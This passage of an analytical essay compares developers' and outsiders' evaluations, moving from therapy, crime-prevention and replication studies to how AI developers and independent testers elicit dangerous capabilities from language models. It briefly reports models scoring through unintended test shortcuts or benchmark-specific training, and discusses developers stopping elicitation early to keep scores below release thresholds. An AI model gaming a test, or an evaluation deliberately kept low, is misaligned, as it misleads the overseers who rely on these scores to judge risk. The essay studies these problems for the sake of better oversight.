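There is less evidence that financial or career interests cause such errors. Eisner and Humphreys compared evaluations of family programmes in which a conflict of interest was likely with those in which it was not. According to *Effectiveness of a universal health-promoting parenting program*, they found larger effects where a conflict was likely, but the difference was not significant. Readers often lack the information to judge this for themselves. *Disclosure of Financial Conflicts of Interests in Interventions* (Eisner,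 Humphreys and colleagues, 2015) examined 134 articles that programme developers had co-authored about four widely sold programmes, and found that 92 lacked a full disclosure.

### Outsiders who want a programme to fail

Sherman and Strang (2009), in *Testing for Analysts’ Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, replied that Eisner was looking for bias in only one direction, and compared his approach to a one-tailed statistical test, which can detect a difference one way but not the other. Independent evaluators also have motives, since they may come to see a popular programme as a target or expect a negative result to attract more attention. A government agency that pays for the evaluation may want good news, and an evaluator who hopes for another contract may supply it. A programme developer may also look harder for harm than an outsider would, much as an AI developer may report bad news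 about its own model.

Their example of an outsider's bias against success is the Kansas City patrol experiment of the 1970s. Robbery differed substantially between areas with more and fewer police patrols, but with only 15 patrol areas, a difference of that size could not be statistically significant. The published conclusion that patrol had no effect on crime influenced policing for almost two decades, until a trial with 110 hot spots found that it did have one. Sherman co-wrote the report on that later trial, so he has a stake in this history. His point about the statistics is still right, but the Kansas City evaluators may have made an ordinary mistake about significance, without wanting patrols to fail.

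Sherman and Strang's main evidence comes from their own work on restorative justice conferences, where an offender meets the victim and others affected by the crime to discuss the harm and agree on how to repair it. They had designed or directed 12 randomised trials of these conferences. They analysed the four in Canberra themselves, while independent evaluators analysed seven in Britain and one in Indianapolis. All the figures below compare reconvictions over two years, and a negative number means fewer reconvictions among offenders assigned to a conference.

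| Trials | Who analysed them | Average effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four in Canberra | Sherman and Strang | 0.00 | −0.16 to 0.16 |
| Seven in Britain and one in Indianapolis | Independent evaluators | −0.19 | −0.29 to −0.09 |

The programme developers therefore reported a worse result than the outsiders. Sherman and Strang call this a "black swan" that refutes an apparently universal pattern. However, Eisner had said explicitly that many independent trials succeed, and the cynical view is only that programme developers exaggerate on average, which is compatible with one exception.

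The exception is also less secure than it looks in the table. The gap of 0.19 has a confidence interval of roughly 0.00 to 0.38, so it is only just statistically significant. Much of it comes from a Canberra trial with drink-drivers, a group that none of the outsiders' trials covered. In that trial, reconvictions were 47% higher among offenders assigned to a conference, but the absolute difference was small, at 0.09 convictions per offender instead of 0.06. The other three Canberra trials average about −0.07, with a confidence interval wide enough (−0.33 to 0.19) to include the outsiders' result.

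Sherman and Strang concede several other differences. Many of the comparisons outside Canberra tested conferences as an addition to ordinary criminal justice, whereas the Canberra trials tested them as an alternative to prosecution. The Canberra police kept changing leaders and systems, while delivery elsewhere was more stable and competent. The offenders differed too. Aboriginal offenders in Canberra reacted very badly to conferences, and arrests rose by more than 300% in the conference group but not among those who went to court. Sherman and Strang found this because they looked for it, and none of the independent evaluators reported trying an analysis by race.

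According to the high fidelity view, a programme developer provides stable and competent delivery. In Canberra, the developers were on site, trained the whole police department and pressed officers to refer more cases, but they didn't run the police and could not secure that kind of delivery.

The British trials are more interesting than the contrast with Canberra because they separate delivery from evaluation. Sherman and Strang directed the programme, and Joanna Shapland's team at Sheffield University evaluated it. This is close to one of the missing combinations in the experiment proposed for psychotherapy, in which proponents deliver the treatment and outsiders report on it. If programme developers' good results came only from their own reporting, the benefit should have disappeared, but it remained, with an average effect of about −0.18 across the seven British trials.

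The separation was imperfect, though. Shapland's draft report counted how many offenders were reconvicted at all. Sherman, invited to comment, argued that this measure worked against the programme and recommended pooling the seven trials and counting how often each offender was reconvicted. Shapland added that analysis, which showed 27% fewer reconvictions and a significant overall pattern, although none of the seven trials was significant alone. Sherman's advice may have been statistically sound, since a count of reconvictions contains more information than a yes or no. But Sherman had helped develop the programme and had seen the draft before proposing the analysis that made the programme look better, so the outsiders' favourable verdict was partly due to a developer. People who hold the cynical view worry about this kind of choice.

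The history of these trials also shows why reviewers struggle to decide who counts as a programme developer. In Canberra, Sherman told the police that he was the independent evaluator, and compared himself to the man who tested Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. Yet he and Strang wrote progress reports with John Braithwaite, an open advocate of restorative justice, and worked to improve the programme's delivery. For the British trials, the government made them choose between funding as developers and funding as evaluators. Almost none of this appeared in the published research. A reviewer who relied on the articles could easily have misclassified the Canberra team, and reclassifying it would remove the counterexample.

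Sherman and Strang proposed a checklist for bias against success, to complement Eisner's list for bias in favour of it. Its warning signs include measuring only whether offenders were reconvicted, failing to report a small trial's statistical power, and delaying the publication of good results. They admitted that they had delayed some results themselves, both good and bad, because they wanted to pool all the trials first. They also doubted that anyone could apply either list reliably. With either list, a reviewer would have to infer a motive from choices that often have an innocent explanation.

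### Failed repetitions and the skill of the experimenter

In laboratory psychology, the proponent is the researcher who first reported an effect, and the outsider is a researcher who repeats the experiment. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 published studies and reproduced the original result in roughly two in five, depending on the definition of success. Defenders of the original findings could answer that the new researchers lacked the skill to produce the effect, which is the expertise explanation again.

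In a famous experiment, Bargh and colleagues (1996) reported that people who unwittingly read words associated with old age walked away from the laboratory more slowly. Doyen and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment with a larger sample and automatic timing, and found no effect. They then recruited new experimenters and told half to expect slower walking and half to expect faster walking. Participants who had read the words did walk more slowly, but only with experimenters who expected them to. Since the experimenters differed in what they believed and had no special training, skill does not explain the result. An experimenter's belief can apparently change what participants do, as well as how researchers describe it.

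Gilbert and colleagues (2016) offered evidence from the 100 repetitions that seemed to favour skill. The original researchers could comment on the plans before the repetitions began. Repetitions succeeded about 60% of the time when the original researchers had endorsed the plan, and about 15% when they had not. The unendorsed plans may have been bad, but a researcher who privately doubts a finding may also be slower to approve a plan for testing it. That doubt would then predict failure even if the plan was sound.

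Ebersole and colleagues (2020) tested this directly in *Many Labs 5*. They chose ten of the studies whose original researchers had raised concerns beforehand about the plan for repeating them. Only one of the ten had produced a significant result when repeated. The team revised each plan and had experts formally review it before collecting any data. Typically six or seven laboratories per study then ran both the old and revised versions, with a median of about 1,280 participants per study. If the original researchers' objections explained the failures, the revised versions should have produced clearly larger effects.

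They hardly differed. The median correlations for the ten effects were as follows.

| Version | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Original studies | 0.37 |
| First repetitions | 0.11 |
| New repetitions, old plan | 0.04 |
| New repetitions, plan revised after expert review | 0.05 |

A researcher needs about 55 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.37, and more than 3,000 for one of 0.05. The expert review did almost nothing to narrow the gap between those correlations. This was a fair test of the review, because the team had deliberately picked cases in which an expert had objected to the first attempt to repeat the study. A faulty plan for the repeat experiments is therefore no longer a good explanation for the gap in these ten studies.

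*Many Labs 5* tested advice that experts can write down. A reviewer can say that the instructions are confusing, that the participants are too old, or that the pictures will mean nothing to people in another country. The study did not vary hands-on skill, since the same laboratories ran both versions. If the original experimenters had a skill they never wrote down, both versions would have lacked it and both would have failed. A supervisor who listens to a therapist's sessions every week passes on much more than a reviewer who comments once on a plan. Experimenters also tend to have less discretion than therapists, so the same result might not hold for therapy.

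The ten effects may also have been too small for even skilled researchers to detect. When Ebersole and colleagues combined the original studies with all the repetitions, the median correlation was only 0.07. Expert advice cannot produce a result where there is almost no effect, but it might still help with a treatment that works and is hard to deliver. To test this, researchers would have to take an effect that several independent teams had already reproduced and compare newcomers who had only the written plan with newcomers trained in person by the original team.

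## Whether AI developers draw more out of their own models than outsiders do

This dispute is simpler for AI models than for therapies because two teams can test the same model on the same tasks. A gap between an AI developer's score and an outsider's can't reflect a difference in true efficacy, as it could if each team had tested a different therapy, so it must come from chance, skill or bias. A developer may have reasons not to use all its skill when the ability being tested is dangerous, but that is separate from how much skill it has.

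### What elicitation consists of

A language model takes in text and produces more text, and the tester decides almost everything else. The tester writes the prompt, which contains the model's instructions, and chooses tools that let the model run code or search the web. Software called a scaffold connects the model to its tools so that it can work in steps. The tester also sets the number of attempts and a budget, usually in tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). Many models refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal looks like a failure unless the tester has a version that doesn't refuse. The tester may also train the model further on similar tasks.

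Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, showed how much these choices can matter by redoing part of *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), a set of security tests from Meta. Meta's version gave the model an entire program and asked for an immediate answer in a fixed format, with no room for reasoning. Glazunov and Brand let the model reason at length, use tools and check its answers. On one set of tests, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo rose from the 0.05 that Meta had published to a perfect 1.00. They also ran Meta's prompt with extra attempts, which helps show where the gain came from.

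| Attempts per task | Meta's prompt | Tools and room to reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Most of the gain came from the tools and the reasoning. Extra attempts with Meta's prompt earned only partial credit, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score with that prompt to level off at about 0.50.

Weaker models gained less. With 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with Meta's prompt and only 0.21 with the tools, perhaps because it couldn't manage so many steps. Adding one sentence to the prompt, stating the aim of the task, raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to 0.72.

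A second set of tests shows how easy it is to overstate such gains. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 in Meta's paper to 0.76, but Glazunov and Brand had also changed how the tests detected success, and some problems had an unintended easy solution. Once they removed that solution and detected success the same way throughout, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with Meta's prompt and 0.55 with the tools, using 20 attempts.

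Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, lists the rise from 5% to 100% among examples of AI companies under-eliciting their models. But GPT-4 Turbo was neither Meta's model nor Google's, so both companies were outsiders, and the one with more expertise in the field got the higher score. Meta had used default settings and called its runs a case study, but it still concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence. Its tests were too weak to support that conclusion. Stein-Perlman notes in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* that Meta's next version listed the lack of tools and reasoning as a limitation and then used the same method again.

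The number of attempts can change a developer's own results just as much. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, and later recalculated it as about 0.72 by counting several attempts. A model that solves a task 10% of the time will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. Which figure is relevant depends on the danger. The figure for several attempts is more relevant when someone can check whether an attempt worked and loses little when it fails, because they can keep trying.

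A larger budget usually helps, but not always. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four systems between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, and all of them kept improving on all four benchmarks, though by less and less. Making more attempts explains part of this improvement. If one run makes a single attempt and another makes ten equally promising ones, the best of the eleven will be among the ten 10 times out of 11. Ten times the budget therefore usually gives a better solution, even if the model learns nothing from one attempt to the next.

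On some tests, a larger budget improves scores only slightly. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that scores rose with the budget on Cybench, a set of problems from security competitions, but not consistently on a benchmark of defensive work. In a joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model gained almost nothing on Cybench from a much larger budget. Such a result does not show that the model has reached its limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also found large differences between benchmarks, and warned that weak gains may reflect the testers' protocol, since different tools might have made better use of the tokens.

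### Why a score is a lower bound

A model can't solve tasks that are beyond it, so elicitation can only bring its score closer to what it can do:

**measured score = ability − shortfall in elicitation**

A model's score can fall short of its ability but cannot exceed it. If a developer reports 25% and an outsider gets 40% on the same test, the model's ability is at least 40%, whatever the reason for the developer's lower figure. The highest score anyone has obtained is therefore the best available lower bound on the model's ability. No score gives an upper bound, because someone else may later get a higher one.

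When two teams test the same model for a dangerous ability, the lower score is usually the one to doubt. In therapy trials, sceptics usually doubt the higher result instead, for example when a therapy's proponents report an effect size of 0.60 and outsiders report 0.30.

The inequality can fail because luck can push a score above the model's true ability, and picking the highest of many scores makes this worse. If ten equally good teams test a model and chance moves each score by about 3 points, the highest score will be 4.6 points too high on average.

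The model may also get the answer in a way the test's designers did not intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. After improving its detection of cheating, Anthropic lowered one score from 74.72% to 74.01% and another from 82.62% to 82.07%. Those corrections are small, but training may cause a larger, more general problem. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on. A model trained this way can do well on the benchmark without being equally good at the real work.

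A high score may also come mostly from the scaffold. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) put a very small model into a system with many hand-built parts, and the system found all nine flaws they had planted in a program. Without the hand-built parts, the same model found none by the strict criterion and two by a looser one. The score of nine out of nine is a sound lower bound on what the model and that system can do together, but it gives little information about what the model contributed.

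A model's measured ability also depends on how much is spent on the test. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish a model's average performance from the best it can do with ample resources and some help past incidental obstacles, such as a form that asks for proof of being human. They report that one experiment of the second kind, in which Anthropic had Claude write a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), cost about $20,000. That is too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, so benchmarks use cheaper tasks and tend to miss what a model could do for someone willing to pay.

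### Where each side should have the edge

A developer has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so it can train the model further for a test. Outsiders can do this only if the developer releases the weights or offers training as a service. The developer can also stop the model from refusing requests. When Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help with biological weapons, it used a version without the usual safeguards where one was available, gave the model tools, refined the prompts by studying failures, and took the best of several answers.

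Developers also know what a model was trained on. A model trained with one text editor will probably work better with that editor than with an unfamiliar one. Developers have computing power, too. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* describes how Anthropic obtained some of that model's benchmark results by generating 256 responses and choosing the best with a scoring model it had trained. An outsider could buy 256 responses but would not have the scoring model.

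Even a developer's published scores can hide this kind of advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 74.01% on BrowseComp as a single agent and 82.07% when several copies worked together, so an outsider who used a single agent would have scored about 8 points lower.

Cost can limit which model settings outsiders test. Starace (2026) planned to test five models with reasoning on for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, but ran them all with reasoning off because its cost varied unpredictably between providers.

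Outsiders have an advantage when a test requires specialist knowledge. An AI developer employs many people who understand models but fewer who have spent their careers finding security flaws or growing viruses. Specialists know which steps are hard, which tools help, and when a model that seems stuck needs only a hint. Outsiders also have more time, since a developer usually wants to finish testing before release, while outsiders can keep trying for months afterwards. There are also many of them, and under the lower-bound reading only the best has to beat the developer.

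Developers sometimes borrow this expertise. Anthropic evidently thought its own tools were not enough to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet's network security skills, and also used a specialised scaffold from outside collaborators. The model solved none of Anthropic's four network security challenges with general tools. With the scaffold, it achieved all the objectives in two of three larger simulated networks. The tasks were different, so these results don't isolate what the scaffold added, and Anthropic noted that the scaffold did not yet work outside those scenarios.

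### Developers' scaffolds against general ones

In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the most direct test of one part of the developers' edge. It compared its two usual general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI offer their customers and have optimised for their own models. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts and then sees the result. Triframe has the model propose several actions at each step, rate them, and carry out the best one. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time.

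METR resampled its results many times and counted how often the developer's scaffold did better. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, an almost even split. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. If anything, the outsider's scaffold did better there, but the difference was not statistically significant, which would usually require a figure below about 2.5% or above 97.5%.

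METR listed several reasons why the comparison might be unfair to the developers. Their scaffolds might need more tokens, so METR gave Claude Code four times the budget, but the preliminary result barely changed. METR had also used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might suit the Codex scaffold better. It doubted that switching models would more than double the time horizon, but the effect could still be large. The software connecting the developers' scaffolds to METR's tests was also somewhat rough.

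Claude Code and Codex mostly serve people who check on the work and answer questions, but METR's tests involve no such person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, though no user was there to reply. A developer that wanted a high score on an unattended test would presumably fix that first. METR's result therefore shows that the developers' products gave no clear advantage on these tasks, but the developers' own testers, with their private tools and unrestricted models, might still have done better.

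METR is also an unusually capable outsider. According to Starace, it spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning the scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study. Preliminary figures suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so METR compared each developer's scaffold with the better of its own two.

An outsider who uses a general scaffold may get much worse results from a model than its developer does. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding flaws in software, tested two Chinese models in their developers' scaffolds and in a neutral one, Terminus 2. Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 solved 16.7% of the tasks in its developer's scaffold and 3.7% in the neutral one. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max solved 13.3% and 0.0%. Kimi used the tools more in the neutral scaffold but still solved fewer tasks, so doing more work does not explain its better result in Moonshot's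 scaffold.

This is the clearest recent case of a developer's tools drawing more out of its own model. *SWE-Test* acknowledges that two models are a small sample, but the result matters for dangerous-capability tests because a score of zero is easy to misread. Anyone who tested Qwen3.7-Max only in the neutral scaffold might have concluded that it could not do these tasks at all.

Starace tested how much scores can depend on the choice of scaffold, even when no developer is involved, by running five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, or 14 if runs affected by a software fault are counted as failures instead of being left out. For GPT-5.5 the gap was only 6 points, and some of that is probably chance,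 since the best and worst scores would differ somewhat even if all three scaffolds were equally good. Chance can't plausibly explain a 28-point gap, but different tools may explain part of it, because the simplest scaffold had a different set from the other two.

On the harder tasks, Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, gained the most from a structured scaffold. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, which would have made outsiders' mistakes matter less over time. The structured multi-agent scaffold also beat the simple loop for Claude models but not for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. An outsider who tests every company's model in the same scaffold to be fair may therefore favour one company without knowing it.

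That might matter less for comparisons between models. Starace cites a study of 33 scaffolds by Ndzomga (2026), in which changing the scaffold made scores hard to predict but left the ranking of the models fairly stable. A customer choosing between two models mostly needs the ranking, but judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold requires the score itself.

### GPT-5 in a security company's system

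OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a system card, the report that developers publish on their tests of a new model. The card described modest cyberattack abilities. GPT-5 did about as well as an earlier model, o3, on security competition problems, and solved none of the simulated network scenarios without help. About a week later, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that the same model had transformed their company's product, which searches customers' websites for security flaws.

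On XBOW's internal benchmark, the success rate rose from 55% with the previous models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini combined, to 79% with GPT-5. In a single run, the GPT-5 version found 70% of the flaws the old version found, while the old version found only 23% of the flaws the GPT-5 version found. Those percentages have different bases, so they do not mean that GPT-5 was three times as good. In a trial on real websites whose owners had invited such tests, the GPT-5 version broke into nearly twice as many sites as the old version in the same time.

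XBOW compared GPT-5 with other models inside its own system, and OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3 on different tasks. No task appears in both sets of results, so they don't show that XBOW got twice as much out of GPT-5 as OpenAI did. De Moor and Ziegler say they do not dispute OpenAI's assessment, and they quote its warning that the results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability". XBOW also sells the system that it credits with getting more out of GPT-5, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

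XBOW kept most of its system the same and changed the model, so the improvement from 55% to 79% was due to GPT-5, at least in combination with that system. OpenAI's tests had shown no comparable improvement over o3. De Moor and Ziegler had not got much out of o3 either, so GPT-5 seems to have had an advantage over o3 that appeared in their system but not in OpenAI's tests. A developer that judges a new model by whether it beats the last one could therefore miss a real improvement.

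OpenAI had also asked Irregular, a specialist security firm, for an opinion. Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* found clear progress in planning and carrying out several steps, but also cases where the model identified the right approach and then failed to pursue it. The firm concluded that GPT-5 was not yet a dependable tool for attackers. This is closer to OpenAI's view than to XBOW's, even though Irregular, like XBOW, knows the field. But the two firms' findings are compatible, because a system that assigns many agents to a target and checks each result can make good use of a model that succeeds only some of the time.

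Outside tests sometimes support a developer's claim that its model is dangerously capable. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that it considered too good at finding security flaws to release generally. Riegler and colleagues recount that the UK AI Security Institute tested the model independently and that it was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, a tester who tried only once would have a 70% chance of seeing it fail.

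### Two scores for one Claude model

The best-known case of a developer apparently getting less out of its own model than an outsider did dates from early 2025. Anthropic tested its models on four tasks from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems. A model scores 0 if it does no better than the solution it is given at the start, and 1 if it matches a human expert. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic got 0.21 from the previous model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but METR had earlier got 0.51 from that same model on the same four tasks.

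If both figures are right and measure the same thing, changing the tester made ten times as much difference as switching to the new model (0.30 against 0.03), even though Anthropic had the weights, knew how it had trained the model, and had spent time refining its prompts.

The figures may not measure the same thing, though. Anthropic had modified the tasks, and it wrote in its system card that differences in infrastructure make its scores "not directly comparable" to METR's, without describing those differences. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but conceded in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* that how METR reported its results was complicated and that he had not investigated it. If METR's figure counts the best of several runs and Anthropic's is an average, the number of attempts could explain much of the gap. The samples were also small. One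 of Anthropic's tasks had only four runs, and scores on it varied a lot.

A gap of this size is plausible for that generation of models. Starace cites Pimpale and colleagues (2025), who reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a software-repair benchmark with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. So Anthropic's score could have been 0.30 too low, but the published evidence doesn't establish that it was. Anthropic or METR could easily have settled the question by running the other's set-up on the same model.

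Even 0.51 is well below an expert's score, and Anthropic's conclusion that the model could not do the work of a junior researcher did not depend on this test alone. On a set of 42 harder software problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 23%, against a threshold of 50%. But Stein-Perlman objects that Anthropic counted single attempts on such tasks. Anthropic had earlier planned to count a task as passed if the model solved it once in ten tries, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily. The score would have been higher under that rule, but nobody can tell how much higher without the results for each task.

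### Outsiders who test last year's models

METR, XBOW and Project Zero are unusual outsiders. Most published tests of language models come from academics who want to know whether AI can diagnose a disease or mark an essay. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 such papers in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. For the 12,668 they could score, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, to compare the strongest model tested with the strongest one publicly available at the time of the test.

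The median paper was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released about nine months apart in 2025, differ by 7.9 points. The lag was growing by about 4 points a year.

The true lag is probably smaller than that. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it for most papers. If an estimate is a few months too late, the lag looks larger than it was, because stronger models came out in the meantime. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median lag was 3.52 points. Researchers who report the date may also choose models more carefully, so the typical lag could lie anywhere between the two figures.

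Some of the lag comes from using an old model and some from using a cheap one, such as the "mini" version of a model whose full version was already on sale. Elicitation adds to the problem, but the audit could assess it only from what the papers reported. Of the papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% said whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small shortfalls can compound. If nine aspects of a test each reduce a model's performance by 5%, and the losses multiply, the model retains 63% of its performance. If each reduces it by 10%, the model retains 39%. They caution that real losses don't multiply so neatly, since a larger budget can make up for a poor scaffold, for instance.

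The audit doesn't compare outsiders with developers on the same model, so it can't show that academics are worse at elicitation. It also doesn't show that their conclusions are wrong, since if an old model couldn't diagnose a rare disease, a new one might not be able to either. But about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than the model tested, and a reader would naturally take these as claims about current systems.

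Someone checking a developer's low score against outside tests should therefore ask which model the outsiders tested, in what scaffold, and with how many attempts. If a developer reports that its new model can't do something dangerous, and a dozen academic papers agree, the papers may add almost no evidence, because most of them probably tested weaker models with fewer tools. A low score from one specialist team that spent a month trying to raise it is much better evidence.

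## When the developer has reason to want a low score

In a therapy trial, skill and bias both raise the proponent's result, so we can't tell from a good result which of them produced it. In a dangerous-capability test, skill raises the score a developer gets from its model, but bias usually lowers it, because the developer usually has reason to want a low score. A high score from the developer is therefore unusually credible, while a low one is harder to interpret because it can come from a weak model, an unskilled tester or a tester who stopped early.

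A developer may want a low score because a high one can be expensive. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI developers have tied their decisions about releasing models to capability thresholds. A model that crosses one may need costly safeguards, and its release may have to wait while competitors go ahead. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on a document that Anthropic published in August 2026, lists what the company plans to have in place by the time AI greatly speeds up its research. This includes security projects to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers, and complete logs of critical development work, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was still some way from completing these plans.

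### What each pattern of scores shows

Suppose a model could solve 80% of the tasks in a test of cyberattack skills under the best possible testing. Its developer has the staff and tools to get it to 75% but stops at 50%. An outside team with less access does all it can and gets 55%. The public sees only the 50% and 55% scores.

The shortfall in elicitation now has two parts:

**measured score = ability − points lost through lack of skill − points lost by stopping early**

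For the developer, this is 80 − 5 − 25 = 50. For the outsider, it is 80 − 25 − 0 = 55. "Skill" here includes access to the model's weights and computing power. If the outsider always does its best, subtracting one score from the other gives:

**developer's score − outsider's score = developer's advantage in skill − points the developer lost by stopping early**

In the example, this is 20 − 25 = −5. In the therapy trials, the corresponding gap was skill plus bias. Here one is subtracted from the other, which changes what an observer can infer. The table shows two possible explanations for each of three pairs of published scores.

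| Developer reports | Outsider gets | Developer could have reached | Developer's advantage in skill | Points lost by stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55 | 50 | −5 | 0 |
| 50 | 55 | 75 | 20 | 25 |
| 55 | 55 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | 55 | 75 | 20 | 20 |
| 70 | 55 | 70 | 15 | 0 |
| 70 | 55 | 75 | 20 | 5 |

If the outsider's score is higher, the developer's testing fell short by at least the difference, but the scores don't show why. The developer may have been less skilled or may have stopped early. A developer that denies stopping early has to accept that outsiders are better at using its own model. The more skilled we assume the developer is, the larger the shortfall we have to infer. For example, if the outsider scored 5 points higher, but the developer's greater skill should have put it 20 points ahead, then the developer scored 25 points below what it could have achieved.

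If the developer's score is higher, its advantage in skill is at least as large as the gap, because stopping early can only have lowered its score. Therapy researchers can't draw this conclusion from a proponent's better result. The conclusion holds only if the developer really wanted a low score and the higher score didn't come from luck or an unintended shortcut in the test.

Equal scores from the developer and an outside tester are the most misleading result. In psychotherapy trials, equal results for proponents and outsiders would be reassuring, because skill and bias normally both favour the proponent and so can't cancel out. They can cancel out in a dangerous-capability test, because the developer's skill raises its score while its bias lowers it. Suppose the developer must add safeguards if the model scores 60%. If both testers got 55%, the outside score would look like independent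 confirmation that the model is below the threshold, even if the developer could have reached 75%.

All of this applies only to real differences, and small ones may be due to chance. On a test with 100 tasks, the standard error is about 5 points for a score near 50%, and about 7 points for the gap between two such independent scores. A 5-point gap would be statistically significant only on a test with about 800 tasks or more.

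### Whose skill matters

A clinic that adopts a therapy needs to know what its own staff can achieve with it, so an expert's result may be too high to be useful. A dangerous-capability test should aim for the expert's result, because it is meant to show what a capable misuser could do. A criminal group or a hostile government may employ specialists and let them work for months. It may need to succeed only once, and it can pass its tools on to less skilled people. The developer's 75% would be a better guide to that danger than the outsider's 55%.

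The right target also depends on the misuser's access. Someone who uses the model through a paid service can't change its weights and has to get past its safeguards, so a skilled outsider's score may be a fair guide. Someone who has stolen the weights can retrain the model and remove its refusals, much as the developer can, and so can anyone if the developer publishes the weights.

Expert testing can also overstate the danger. If a virologist on the testing team puts the crucial idea into the prompt, the score partly measures what the virologist knows. The testers should be experts at getting the model to perform well, but they should give it only the help that someone misusing it could provide.

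### How testing can fall short without anyone intending it

A developer can stop early without deliberately choosing to. Suppose the cyberattack test first gives a score of 20%, and each week of work on prompts and tools removes a third of the remaining distance to 80%. The scores after one to five weeks would be 40%, 53%, 62%, 68% and 72%. If the threshold is 60% and a release date is approaching, a team that has reached 53% after two weeks may feel that it has its answer. A team that wanted a high score would have kept working, and one more week would have taken the model over the threshold.

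Error-checking can be as lopsided here as in therapy trials. A high score is the unwelcome result, so staff may search the logs for cheating when the model does surprisingly well, but not for a broken tool when it does badly. Checking for cheating is sensible, but if staff check for nothing else, the errors that remain will mostly be ones that lower the score.

A tester can also choose the number of attempts without much thought. For example, Google DeepMind recalculated a score for AI research, and it rose from 0.15 to 0.72. If the scores were simple success rates and the attempts were independent, allowing about eight attempts would be enough to produce the whole increase. Many benchmarks count a single attempt, so DeepMind may just have followed custom the first time. A company determined to keep the score low would probably not have recalculated it.

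Developers also don't always choose the method that gives the lower score. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that OpenAI reports results on security competition problems as the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. This is a much more thorough way to look for danger than a single attempt.

A company also wants the people who are best at getting a model to perform well to work on its products, so they rarely spend long on a test meant to rule out a capability.

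Companies search much harder for the best result when a high score helps sell a model. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a high place in the resulting ranking is valuable publicity. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before it released its Llama 4 models. If 27 equally good variants had scores that varied by luck with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would average about 20 points above the variants' true level. Real variants also differ in quality, so testing many of them also helps a company find a better model.

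In its 2024 security tests, by contrast, Meta had used default settings, with no tools and no room for the models to reason. The contrast shows how much work a company will do when it wants a high score, and therefore what a serious search for a dangerous ability might look like, though it doesn't prove that Meta wanted low scores on the security tests. Trying 27 set-ups would be legitimate in such a search, provided that the testers ran the best-scoring one again to check that its result wasn't due to chance.

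Dave and colleagues simulated the market for AI evaluations. In their simulation, each company's published benchmark score could rise but never fall, to reflect how companies report their results, and investors put more money into companies with high scores. Developers have no comparable reward for finding a model's maximum score on dangerous-capability tests.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

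Wanting a low result can also affect how a developer interprets evidence it already has. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are useful here because Anthropic let METR see material that the public could not.

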